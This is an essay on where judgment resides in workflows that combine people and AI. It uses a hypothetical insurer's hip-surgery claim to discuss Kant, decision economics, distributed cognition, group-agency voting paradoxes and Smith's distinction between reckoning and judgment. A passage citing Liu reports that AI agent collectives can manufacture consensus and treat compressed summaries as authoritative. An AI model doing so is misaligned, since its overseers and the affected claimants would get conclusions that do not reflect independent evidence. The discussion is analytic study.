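# Where judgment lies in systems that combine people and AI

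## What is judgment, and what would it mean to find it in a system?

Organisations decide many individual cases, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a course of treatment, through workflows. A workflow is an ordered set of steps that turns a case into a decision. People do some of the steps, and AI models and ordinary software do the others. A component is one person, model, rule or tool that does a step. Judgment means settling what to conclude or do in a particular case by weighing what matters in it, and it includes noticing when the usual rule or measure does not fit. When one doctor or loan officer handled a case from start to finish, anyone who wondered whether judgment had gone into it could look at that person, but there is no obvious place to look when a workflow divides the case among several components.

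At a hypothetical health insurer, a policy team writes the coverage rules. An AI model reads each claim and recommends paying or denying it. A nurse checks the recommendation, a physician signs it, and a panel hears appeals from patients whose claims were denied. If asked where the judgment happens, each of these people could plausibly point to someone else. The policy team relies on the clinicians to look at individual patients. The nurse leaves the decision to the physician. The physician relies on the nurse's check, and they all expect the panel to catch anything they miss.

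### Five activities on one claim

Suppose the insurer receives a claim for a 74-year-old woman who has had surgery on a broken hip. Her hospital asks for fourteen days in a rehabilitation facility. The model uses the records of past patients to make a prediction, an estimate of what is likely, and gives her an 85 per cent chance of recovering at home without trouble. It also makes an evaluation, which means scoring against a given criterion. She meets three of the policy team's four criteria for a facility stay. The fourth requires that no able adult lives with the patient, and she has a husband, so the model recommends denial. The nurse compares the scores with the form, finds no mistake and gives approval by letting the recommendation through. The decision is made when the physician signs and a letter goes out, which commits the insurer.

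A physiotherapist has written on page nine of the file that the husband went into hospital with pneumonia two days ago. Somebody needed to ask whether he still counted as an able adult in the house, and what that criterion was for. Nobody did, so the claim has gone through prediction, evaluation, approval and decision without any judgment.

The other activities can also occur separately. The 85 per cent estimate would still hold if the insurer had no criteria, and the model could score the four criteria without forecasting anything. The nurse's approval does not commit the insurer, because the physician can still refuse to sign. If the software denies any claim that still lacks a signature after three days, the insurer has decided without anyone's approval. If a nurse reads page nine, thinks it over and concludes that the insurer should pay, but cannot change the recommendation, the nurse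 has judged the claim but not decided it.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes nearly the same distinctions. In his scheme, prediction estimates what is likely, evaluation assesses a case against a criterion, and judgment determines which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. He adds authorisation, which determines whether those grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. (It helps to split authorisation into approval and decision because, as the insurer's workflow shows, the person who lets a claim pass is often not the person who commits the money.) Hill separates the activities because their costs need not fall together. He is responding to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns scores and classifications for other software to act on, at a price the company claims is low enough for use almost everywhere. An insurer with such a tool could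 score every claim against twenty criteria instead of four and still have no better idea whether they were the right criteria. Adding evaluators also helps less than their number suggests. Hill cites a test by Kohli (2026) in which nine AI evaluators, on three sets of language problems, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Hill's paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it supports the distinctions but doesn't establish how often organisations confuse them.

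### Why a better rule does not remove the need

Rewriting the fourth criterion, the insurer's natural response to the hip claim, can only partly solve the problem. Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason when he defined the power of judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* uses. Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, traces the underlying point, that there can be no rules for applying rules, to Kant's early work on logic.

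Adding rules to settle the claim reproduces the regress. Suppose the policy team adds a rule that an adult counts as able only if he is at home during the recovery. The ward expects to discharge the husband on day five of the fourteen, so it is unclear whether he meets the rule. The team then adds that the adult must be at home for at least half of the recovery. The husband will be, but he will be weak and short of breath, and someone has to say whether he can help his wife out of a chair. Each new rule settles one doubt but introduces terms that something has to match to the facts. Eventually a person or a machine places the case under a rule without consulting a further rule, or the claim never gets settled.

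Many rules rest on terms that nobody disputes. For example, software can test whether a claim arrived before the policy lapsed, and the only judgment involved was made earlier, by whoever chose which date stamp counts as arrival. The regress therefore matters more for rules with open terms, such as "able adult", than for rules with mostly settled ones, such as "received by 31 March".

The regress also doesn't show that a person must be the one to stop it. A trained neural network sorts cases without looking up an explicit rule for each one, much as an experienced clinician does, and the open question for both is whether they sort well. Dunn reads Kant's power of judgment as rooted in feeling, and on that reading a machine without feelings would lack it. But that is a thesis about a faculty of the human mind in Kant's philosophy, and showing that deciding an insurance claim requires that faculty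 would take a separate argument. The regress does show that the insurer can't put all of its judgment into the policy manual.

### The economists' division

Economists who study AI divide the work at a different point. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook model of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action $x$. The payoff $u(x, \theta)$ depends on the action and on some unknown state of the world $\theta$, and a prediction $s$ sharpens the probabilities of the possible states. The best action is the one that maximises

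$$\int u(x, \theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

The textbook takes the payoff function $u$ as known. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgment. Their example is a bank that suspects a card transaction is fraudulent. No matter how well it estimates the probability of fraud, the bank can't act sensibly until it knows how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through.

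The hip claim works the same way. Suppose an unneeded facility stay wastes 10,000 dollars. The model predicts an 85 per cent chance that the patient does not need the stay, so paying for it has an expected loss of 8,500 dollars. If the insurer denies the claim, there is a 15 per cent chance that she needed the stay and is harmed. The expected losses are equal if the insurer values that harm at about 57,000 dollars. With the same prediction, it should pay if it values the harm at more than that and deny if it values the harm at less. Making the model more accurate would not determine what value the insurer should put on the harm.

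Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume only people can do this part. They defend the assumption by saying that AI had no way of inferring what people value beyond rudimentary experiments. In 2025 Agrawal was still saying that only people can weigh values and trade-offs, according to the summary of an interview in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025). Developers now routinely train language models on people's expressed preferences, which is an attempt to infer what people value. The assumption may still hold for many decisions, but it now needs evidence.

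Two features of the economists' account matter for locating judgment. First, judgment can be exercised in advance. The policy team could set the value of a wrongful denial once, in January, and apply it to every claim that year. Second, the account takes the list of actions as given. In the hip claim, the options are to pay or to deny, and nothing in the formula would prompt anyone to add a third. A later paper by the same economists, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), separates "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given state, from "opportunity judgment", recognising a chance to start or improve a process. Including opportunity judgment brings the account closer to the broader sense of the word, though it still leaves out much of what a good clinician does with page nine.

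### Four marks of judgment

If we can't tell from a job title or a signature whether judgment took place, we need other signs of it. Four are enough. They all concern what happens to a case, so we can look for them in a person, a model or a whole workflow.

One mark of judgment is sensitivity to relevant features that nobody encoded. The husband's pneumonia is one such feature, since the claim form has no field for it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, tie judgment to decisions whose objective nobody can write as code. Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, a paper on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, describe an emergency nurse who knows that a routine-looking case may hide something serious and keeps listening for it. A language model can show this sensitivity too, by changing its recommendation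 because of what it reads in the physiotherapist's note, whereas a nurse who only compares tick-boxes does not show it.

Another is the weighing of competing considerations. A points system also combines considerations, but it gives each the same weight in every case. Weighing lets the weights depend on the case. The risk of a second fall is a moderate worry for most patients, but it may outweigh everything else for a woman who lives alone in a house with stairs. One can always write a formula afterwards that reproduces the result, but a formula can replace the weighing only if it exists before the case arrives.

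Judgment also involves noticing that the frame does not fit the case. Koutsikouri and colleagues list relevant questions, including whether the categories are right and what we are failing to see. Kant calls part of this reflecting judgment. According to a summary in PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, determining judgment puts a particular case under a concept we already have, while reflecting judgment starts with the case and must find the concept. The insurer's form, for example, offers a facility or home. It has no box for paying for a visiting nurse until the husband is well, which may be the sensible course.

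Koutsikouri and colleagues argue that automated systems cannot deal with the unknown in this way, because such systems need known data and goals fixed beforehand, and cannot change their ultimate goals. Their paper does not test any system, and it predates most of the language models now in use. The argument also seems to rule out some human judgment, since an emergency nurse can notice that a form has the wrong boxes without changing her ultimate goals.

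The remaining mark is the ability to give and revise reasons, where the outcome depends on the reasons given. Suppose the patient's daughter tells the appeals panel where her father is, and this shows that he can't look after his wife. If the reason for denial was that he could, the panel should change the decision or find another reason for it. A fluent justification is weak evidence that the outcome depended on the reason, since a language model can write a respectable defence of almost any outcome, and a physician can sign first and think of the grounds later. Whether judgment also needs someone who stands behind the reasons is a separate dispute, which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's contrast between "reckoning" and "judgment" has sharpened.

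The marks of judgment come in degrees. People who think judgment requires consciousness will find the list too permissive, but it gives them and their opponents the same facts to argue about.

### What the system includes

To look for the marks in the insurer as a whole, one has to know what it contains. A sociotechnical system consists of people, technology and organisational rules, considered together because the result depends on how they interact. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, include both formal and informal rules among its parts. For systems with AI, they add artificial agents and the technical rules that govern them. One of their examples is a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Whether the agency treats people fairly depends partly on the algorithm, and also on whether staff may depart from its advice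 and whether citizens can object. At the insurer, the equivalents would include how many minutes the nurse has for each file and whether disagreeing with the model means filling in an extra form.

The term "sociotechnical" comes from a study of a British coal mine by researchers from the Tavistock Institute, which Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. Large new machines should have raised the mine's output per worker but didn't. The miners had worked in small, stable teams that were paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up those teams. Studying the machines or the miners separately would not have explained why output per worker hadn't risen.

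Three phrases describe where people stand in relation to an automated process. A human in the loop must act on each case before the decision takes effect. The physician is in the loop as long as no denial goes out without her signature. A human on the loop watches the system act and can step in, like a supervisor who follows the day's denials on a screen and can halt them. A human over the loop sets the goals, rules and limits and reviews results in bulk, as the policy team does, without handling individual cases. Usage varies, and some writers use "over the loop" for live supervision. The appeals panel doesn't fit any of the three well, because it acts after the decision and only on contested claims.

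These positions affect one another. Suppose the policy team lets the software settle any claim on which the model's confidence is at least 95 per cent. Hill points out that such a threshold allocates practical decision rights, whatever the organisation chart shows. By setting it, the policy team, who are over the loop, determine which patients' claims go to a person in the loop.

### Four possible answers

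Judgment might lie in one component. The physician is the usual candidate, but the model or the nurse who reads to page nine could in principle show the marks of judgment instead.

The judgment might lie in the design. The policy team weighed the cost of beds against the harm of wrongful denials when it wrote the criteria, and everything afterwards is just applying them. This may be a complete account of how a plain claim is decided, but it can't be for the hip claim, because the team never considered a husband with pneumonia. Because of the regress, some such case will always turn up.

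Judgment might be nowhere in the system, since every component can do its own step competently while nobody settles what the insurer should do about this particular woman. Hill describes a similar failure, in which many sound evaluations all lack the same premise and the person who authorises the result has no way of seeing that. Several layers of review don't protect against this if every reviewer reads the same summary, and it leaves out page nine.

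Judgment might instead lie in the relations between components. Suppose the model flags the physiotherapist's note but cannot interpret it, the nurse can telephone the ward, the physician can authorise a visiting nurse even though the form has no box for one, and the panel's reversals lead the policy team to rewrite its criteria. Each supplies something the others lack, and the outcome of the claim is correct. Whether the workflow has made a judgment, or the people in it have only made several smaller ones, depends on whether a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

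## Can a workflow reach a judgment that none of its parts holds?

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied teams whose members each did a small part of a mental task, such as working out a ship's position. He concluded that the team and its equipment together did some of the remembering and calculating, a view researchers call distributed cognition. His *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) argues that such systems may have cognitive properties of their own. If a team can remember something that no member has to remember, perhaps it can also make a judgment that no member makes.

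### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and can't hold the plane up at landing speeds, so on the way down the crew changes its shape by extending slats at the front edge and flaps at the back. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and if the plane slows below it before the crew changes the setting, the plane comes close to a stall. Extending the flaps while the plane is still going much faster puts a heavy load on them. The right speeds also depend on the plane's weight, so the crew needs to look them up for every landing.

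*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes this task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. Hutchins had observed crews on more than 100 flights, but his account is stylised and takes its procedures from an airline's manual. One pilot flies, while the other, here called the monitoring pilot, handles the radio, the checklists and the flap handle.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the workload is light, the monitoring pilot reads the plane's weight from the fuel panel. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds.
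2. The monitoring pilot opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. It also gives a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees.
3. The monitoring pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Both pilots slide small pointers, known as speed bugs, to those four values on the rims of their own airspeed dials.
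4. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the plane begins to slow down. When the needle nears the bug at 227, the flying pilot calls out the next setting. The monitoring pilot checks the speed and moves the handle to the label with that name. They continue in the same way as the plane slows further.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with those on the other dial and with the card.

By step 4, neither pilot needs to remember the number 227. The flying pilot only has to see that the needle is near a bug and know which setting goes with that bug. The cockpit stores the speeds from the time the crew looks them up until the crew uses them, so neither pilot has to. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the bugs a memory aid. "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds", he writes, because the pilots' own memories are no better than before. The bugs replace a memory task with the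 easier task of seeing whether the needle is close to a bug.

The cockpit can also catch some errors. If the monitoring pilot picks the wrong card, all the speeds will be wrong. But the card shows the weight it applies to, and the fuel panel a few inches away shows the plane's weight, so either pilot can notice that the two weights don't match.

Hutchins's claim depends on defining memory as a record that a system creates inside itself, saves and later uses to organise what it does. A family with a shopping list on the fridge has a memory in this sense. This definition makes the claim easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to infer judgment from memory. Nearly everything the crew does here follows federal rules or airline policy, and engineers worked out the speeds long before the flight. The cockpit reliably applies their conclusions to the plane's weight that day, but it doesn't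 settle anything they left open.

The crew of Hutchins's ship comes closer to judgment. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises how they fixed the ship's position every few minutes when near land, through steps that were each trivial for the person doing them. Two sailors measured the directions of landmarks through sighting devices and reported them by telephone. A third wrote them in a log, and a fourth drew the lines of sight on a chart and read off the ship's position where they crossed.

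*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship's crew who lost an important piece of navigational equipment to an engineering breakdown on the way into a harbour. The crew tried various arrangements, rather chaotically, before settling on a stable new division of labour. It looked like something a good designer would have chosen, but much of it arose as individuals adapted to the demands in front of them. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

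This is some evidence that a group can show one mark of judgment, responding to a situation its procedures don't fit, without anyone first working out the response. But as long as no one in the crew understood the new arrangement, the group lacked another mark of judgment, because no one could give the reasons for the arrangement or say when to abandon it.

### Cognition without a knower

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted much of Hutchins's account but refused to attribute a mind to the whole system. *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* uses the example of a particle accelerator laboratory. Giere thinks it is a mistake to ask which person gathers the data, since the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather it together. But he treats "cognition" as a scientific term that researchers can extend to such systems, while they can reserve "mind" for creatures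 with brains. He points out that on Hutchins's ship, only the navigator and perhaps an assistant know the ship's position until they tell someone else.

In later papers, which Vaesen quotes and criticises in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Giere attributes belief and knowledge only to a system's human components. A person with a computer can multiply ten-digit numbers faster than they could alone, so the pair does a cognitive task, but it would be odd to say that the pair regrets forgetting the answer. If judging is like knowing in this respect, only the people in an insurer's workflow can judge a claim, even though the workflow as a whole can process it.

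Vaesen thinks this position ends up as the view it was supposed to replace. He takes one of Giere's own examples, the Hubble Space Telescope, and divides the production of knowledge into capturing data, sending it to Earth, making it readable and turning it into knowledge. If only a human scientist can do the last of these, the rest of the system merely supplies data, and the knowledge comes from an individual rather than from the distributed system as a whole.

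Vaesen's objection shows that Giere can't easily say both that the whole system produces knowledge and that only a person can supply what makes it knowledge. Someone who thinks that only people judge could accept this and say that a workflow has one person who judges and several parts that supply input. But that wouldn't mean the physician made the judgment on the hip claim. She signed without settling whether the sick husband counted as an able adult, so if only people can judge, nobody judged that question, even though the workflow included a person.

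### What the Chinese room shows

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a process can produce the right answers without understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and hands back good answers in Chinese without understanding a word.

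According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the slips of paper, and the whole system does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question, because a man could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding the language himself.

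The dispute is unresolved, but the systems reply is right that a whole can't be assumed to lack a property just because a part lacks it, and Searle is right that correct output doesn't establish understanding. An insurer whose nurse and physician only match tick-boxes resembles Searle's room, and its record of correct decisions would not show that anyone understood the claims.

Unlike the room, most workflows have some components that understand the matter. The nurse knows what a broken hip is. The question is then whether a workflow whose members each understand part of a claim can reach a conclusion about it that none of them holds.

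The person at the chart on Hutchins's ship ends up knowing the ship's position, so the ship isn't an example of a judgment that no part holds. Blomberg tentatively suggests that calling a whole system an agent is useful when it works with representations that none of its members has as their own. Otherwise, describing the members and what they tell each other can explain what the system does. Voting is a simple example of a system reaching a conclusion that none of its members holds.

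### Three assessors and a verdict that nobody supports

Suppose the insurer rewrites its rule after the hip claim. It will now pay for a facility stay only if the patient's home is unsafe for her, she is strong enough for daily therapy, and only a facility can provide that therapy. A nurse, an AI model and a physician each assess all three premises.

On the next claim, the nurse thinks the home is safe because the patient's son can move in. The model infers from her heart records that she is too weak for daily therapy. The physician thinks a visiting physiotherapist could provide the therapy. Each accepts the other two premises.

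| | Home is unsafe | Strong enough for therapy | Only a facility can provide it | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Physician | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Every assessor would deny the claim, yet each premise passes by two votes to one. Under the insurer's own rule, a claim is payable if all three premises hold, so the workflow pays if it takes votes on the premises and applies the rule. If it takes a vote on the claim itself, it denies the claim but has no reason to put in the denial letter, because a majority has rejected every available ground for denial.

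None of the assessors has reasoned badly. Lawyers call the same pattern in courts with several judges the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made it the starting point for a general theory of how groups form judgments.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group has to settle several connected questions, such as two or more premises and whether all of them hold. One might want its procedure to meet four conditions:

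- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every assessor equal weight.
- It settles each question only from the assessors' answers to that question, and treats every question alike.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

No procedure meets all four. We can prove this for the insurer's three assessors and three premises. Because the assessors have equal weight and the procedure treats every question alike, the group's answer to a question can depend only on how many assessors say yes. The same rule applies to negated questions, such as whether the home is *not* unsafe. For each statement, the group must accept either the statement or its negation, but not both.

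First, the group must accept any statement that all three assessors accept. Suppose it rejected such statements. It would then have to accept their negations, which no assessor accepts, so in general it would accept statements with no votes. Now take a claim on which all three assessors accept the first two premises and reject the third, and so want to deny the claim. The group would reject the first premise but accept that the claim is payable, which is inconsistent. A statement with three votes must therefore pass, and one with no votes must fail.

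If two votes are enough, the group in the table accepts all three premises but rejects payment, which has no votes, and so contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, one vote must be, because the negation of a statement with two votes has one vote. But then, on another claim, each assessor might accept only one premise, with no two accepting the same one. All three premises would pass with one vote each, while payment would again have none. The group can therefore contradict itself whichever threshold the insurer chooses.

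The theorem implies that a procedure that avoids contradictions on every claim must give up at least one of the conditions. It doesn't imply that groups usually contradict themselves, since the assessors might agree on most claims, and any sensible procedure would work for those. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) explains that when a group does form consistent views, its view on one question may depend in a complicated way on its members' views on many questions, and that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view.

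A premise-based procedure gives up the third condition. It settles the premises by vote and derives the conclusion from them, ignoring what the assessors think about the conclusion. This keeps the group consistent and gives it a reason for what it does. The insurer could instead give up equal weight by letting the physician's answers settle everything, or give up completeness by requiring unanimity and leaving disputed questions open.

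The premise-based procedure also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the questions. Suppose the policy team merges the first two premises into one, so that the assessors vote on whether the home is unsafe *and* the patient is strong enough for therapy. The nurse's and the model's answers are now both no, so the workflow denies the claim, even though the facts, the assessors' opinions and the rule for when a claim is payable are the same.

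An assessor can also exploit the procedure. If the nurse is sure that the claim should fail and expects to lose the vote on the home, she can falsely answer that the patient is too weak for therapy. That premise then fails by two votes to one, which prevents a payment that her honest answers would have allowed.

### Is the payment a judgment?

In a literal sense, the answer is yes, because the workflow in the example concludes that the claim is payable and none of its components does. But an output can belong to the whole system without being a judgment. A bathroom scale, for example, gives a reading that none of its springs holds.

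The payment has at least one mark of judgment, in that it depends on reasons. If the son turns out to live abroad and the nurse changes her answer, the basis for the decision changes too. If someone shows that the model was right about the patient's heart, the assessors can change their votes and the claim fails. A vote on the conclusion alone would not connect the outcome to reasons in this way.

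The other marks are hard to find beyond the individual assessors. The model may have detected something unusual in the heart records, but the rule receives only its "no". An answer the nurse is barely persuaded of counts as much as one the physician firmly holds. Nobody asks whether the three questions suit this patient. The formula was set before the claim arrived, so it cannot be a weighing of this particular case.

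Most conspicuously, the workflow ignores the fact that all three assessors would deny the claim. There are at least two ways to interpret their agreement. If the majority is right about each premise, every assessor has made exactly one mistake, and the insurer should pay. Alternatively, all three may have sensed that a facility is wrong for this patient and expressed the same doubt by rejecting different premises. How often a majority is right depends partly on how independent the assessors' errors are, but that frequency can't settle which interpretation fits this patient. Somebody has to look at the three sets of reasons together, which the premise-based procedure doesn't require.

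The payment is therefore best understood as the output of a formula. The assessors judged the premises, and the policy team judged which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. No one judged whether to pay, given everything the assessors found.

This standard doesn't rule out human judgment, even though a person's brain also combines signals through processes that no single neuron understands. A physician's conclusion remains open to the rest of what she believes. If she learns that two colleagues oppose it for different reasons, she can reopen the question, and what she learns about one premise can change her view of another. The insurer's rule can't do either, but a group could be organised to do both.

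### Noticing and repairing inconsistency

On List and Pettit's theory, a group needs more than a voting rule to be an agent. List defines an agent as something that has representations of how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by its representations. Companies, courts and states can meet these conditions. List argues that they really do, since social scientists can't explain their behavior without treating them as agents, and we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require. He adds that people can cooperate without forming a group agent.

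Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that acting together is not enough to make people a group agent. People on a beach might form a human chain to save a drowning child, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A group agent has to be able to pursue its purposes in varied circumstances. It also needs coherent attitudes and a settled basis for updating them as circumstances change, one that would survive a change of staff.

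It is doubtful that the three-assessor workflow passes this test. It will process the next thousand claims the same way even if the nurse and physician leave. But if a patient needs something other than a facility stay, the workflow has no way to work out what the insurer's purposes require.

As the theorem shows, a group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe one way to handle this, which they call the straw-vote procedure. The group votes on each question as it comes up and checks the result against what it already accepts. If there is a conflict, the members are told about it and decide whether to withdraw the latest answer or revise an earlier one. The result can depend on the order in which the questions arose, so the procedure doesn't guarantee the right answer. Unlike fixed premise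 voting, though, it makes the group respond to its own inconsistency.

For the insurer, this means finding out which part of the workflow would detect the conflict in the table and which could repair it. Under the premise-based rule, perhaps none would detect it, because the assessors fill in the premises, the software adds up the answers, and nobody records that all three assessors would deny the claim. The first repair is therefore to add a box for each assessor's overall recommendation.

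With that box on the form, ordinary software can flag every claim that qualifies for payment under the rule but that all the assessors would deny. A language model could look for less obvious conflicts between cases. For example, the insurer might have accepted a visiting physiotherapist as good enough for one patient in March, then told a similar patient in June that only a facility would do. Such inconsistencies can build up over many claims without appearing in any single file.

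Repair is harder because we can tell from logic that something has to change, but not what. The assessors could reconsider a premise after reading each other's reasons, decide that the three premises leave something out and ask the policy team for a fourth, or stand by the payment. To choose among these, someone has to weigh what matters in the claim and ask whether the rule fits it, which is judgment in the full sense.

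Where that judgment lies depends on who makes the choice. If the software sends the flagged claim to the physician and she decides it alone, the judgment is hers, and the rest of the workflow has only routed the claim to her. If the assessors discuss the claim and all conclude that the insurer should pay, they have judged together, but each of them also holds that conclusion.

In the clearest case of a judgment that none of the parts holds, people uncomfortably settle on a conclusion that each of them privately rejects. Suppose the nurse and physician discuss the claim with the model's reasons in front of them, and both still privately think it should fail. But they decide that the insurer should pay, because a majority supports each ground and the insurer paid a similar claim in March. They write down those reasons and would let new evidence overturn them. The conclusion responds to this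 case, but neither of them would have reached it alone.

A sceptic can reply that the two people judged what the insurer should do, which is a different question from what they would do themselves. That seems right, and it limits what the example proves, because people in the workflow still made the deciding judgment. The view that the claim merits payment belongs to the group, as do the reasons and past commitments that support it. Whether the group could be held accountable for that view is a separate question.

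### When some of the members are AI

In a 2021 paper, List draws a parallel between group agents and AI systems. Both are agents distinct from any individual human. They take in information from different sources, combine it and must keep their beliefs consistent as new information arrives. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. If that is right, replacing one human assessor with a model doesn't by itself disqualify a workflow from being an agent, because the functions matter more than the material that carries them out.

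But List also notes that a group agent's attitudes are made up of its members' attitudes, whereas an AI system's designers and operators only influence it causally. A mixed workflow combines the two relations. The nurse's, physician's and model's votes all help make up the group's view, but the model's designers only influenced its vote and could not necessarily have predicted it. The voting theorem applies to all three votes in the same way, because its proof uses only the pattern of answers, regardless of whether a person gave them.

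It may matter to the theory of group agency, though. Pettit argues that human group agents need their members' intentional acquiescence, which means that members knowingly go along with the parts they and others play, even if unwillingly. He contrasts this with an ant colony, which can act like a single agent although each ant contributes more or less mechanically. An AI assessor with no grasp of the group would be closer to an ant in this respect, and the insurer would then be a human group agent with some components that aren't members. Pettit doesn't discuss that mixture in his account of acquiescence, and it is not obvious how many members a workflow could replace before the account stopped applying.

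*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) examines AI agents that companies organise like human teams, with planners, reviewers and managers. It calls such a collective a "partial organizational analogue". The collective divides work and produces joint results, as a human organisation does, but it is held together by prompts (such as the instructions that make an agent review), stored memory, permissions and checks rather than by trust, professional identity and responsibility.

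This difference affects whether agents can do the repair work that List and Pettit describe. Liu warns that agents can lose context in handoffs, treat a compressed summary as authoritative, and manufacture consensus. A committee of agents "creates text that may or may not reflect independent evidence". If the insurer asked three copies of one model to discuss the claim in the table, they might quickly agree on a consistent set of answers. But they might agree only because they tend to converge, without taking the son, the heart records or the visiting physiotherapist into account.

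Liu reports that arrangements copied from human organisations often do worse when they add handoffs that lose information, and that agents do better when they share a record that others can inspect. The evidence comes from a simulation of 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation, along with runs of real language models on work such as legal review and software repair. The main measure of success is

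$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{quality} \times \text{probability of success}}{1 + \lambda \times \text{cost}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts and the cost includes the burden of moving context between agents. An arrangement with many handoffs therefore starts at a disadvantage under this measure, even if its answers are equally good. The results bear on how efficiently agents coordinate, and they leave open whether a collective of agents can decide which of its own conflicting conclusions to give up for good reasons.

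## Is deciding well enough, or must someone answer for the judgment?

Suppose the insurer buys a better model that reads the whole file. It finds the physiotherapist's note on page nine, infers that a man in hospital can't look after his wife, and recommends a visiting nurse. Suppose it also handles other odd claims as well as the company's best physician. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the model has judged anything.

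On the performance account, judgment is reliable sensitivity to what matters in a case, including cases unlike any the judge has met before. A model with that sensitivity judges. On the commitment account, the judge must also be oriented to the world beyond the case file, care about the outcome, and answer for the decision. Answering for a decision means being the party others can ask for reasons, who can give those reasons and be held to them.

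If the performance account is right, the insurer should test the model on difficult claims and let it decide them if it does well. But under the commitment account, no test score would be enough to justify letting the model decide.

### Smith's argument

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith defended a version of the commitment account in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He built on the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought computers fall short because they don't "give a damn". Smith said that computers do reckoning, by which he meant manipulating representations they receive as input. He defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", a passage the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*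 states the argument briefly in five premises, each open to an objection.

**Judgment requires orientation to the world, not just to representations of it.** The nurse takes the claim file to be about a real woman and a real house, and if the house turned out to be different, she would think the file was wrong. The objection is that everyone knows the world only through some kind of report. The nurse has the file and a telephone, and the insurer could give a model both. Smith could reply that this only gives the model more input, but then it is hard to say how the nurse could show her orientation to the world in a way that a well-equipped model couldn't.

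**A judge must tell appearance from reality and defer to reality.** If Smith's coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. The objection is that this is a skill, and software can have some of it. A hospital monitor can reject a body temperature of 400 degrees, and a language model can question a claim for treatment on 30 February. Smith's example requires more generality than the monitor has, because nobody gave him a rule for cups that seem to leap. But generality comes in degrees, and we can test for it.

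Smith says that a judge must have something at stake and must care about it. But stakes can ruin judgment, as when a physician's bonus depends on denials. Smith partly answers this objection with the word "dispassionate", because he wants the judge to care about getting the answer right. Still, a nurse who has stopped caring by the end of a double shift may turn to page nine out of habit. If caring matters because it makes people check, something else could make a machine check. Smith needs a further reason to say that caring is part of judgment itself, and he doesn't give one in the short statement.

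**A judge must question its own categories.** Smith calls a way of dividing the world into objects and properties a registration scheme. The insurer's choice between "facility" and "home" is a small example. He compares relying on such a scheme to leaving a child in charge who, after a catastrophe, might say he had done everything he was told. No set of instructions can include everything relevant, so a judge must be ready to revise the scheme "dynamically, continuously and ever vigilantly". The objection is that hardly anyone does this, certainly not a physician who signs forty claims in an afternoon. Taken literally, the requirement leaves very little human judgment to contrast with reckoning, and if it is only an ideal, it can't tell us which components of a workflow judge.

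**Present AI systems do none of this.** Smith wrote his book before large language models became widespread, so this premise needs newer support. Mitchell thinks it is still true. She argues that language models receive a world that people have already sorted into words, and that they have no self for which anything is at stake, though she presents the point about the self as her own view. The argument also risks being true only by definition. If reckoning just means processing without commitment, then reckoning systems lack judgment, but it remains an open question whether a particular model only reckons.

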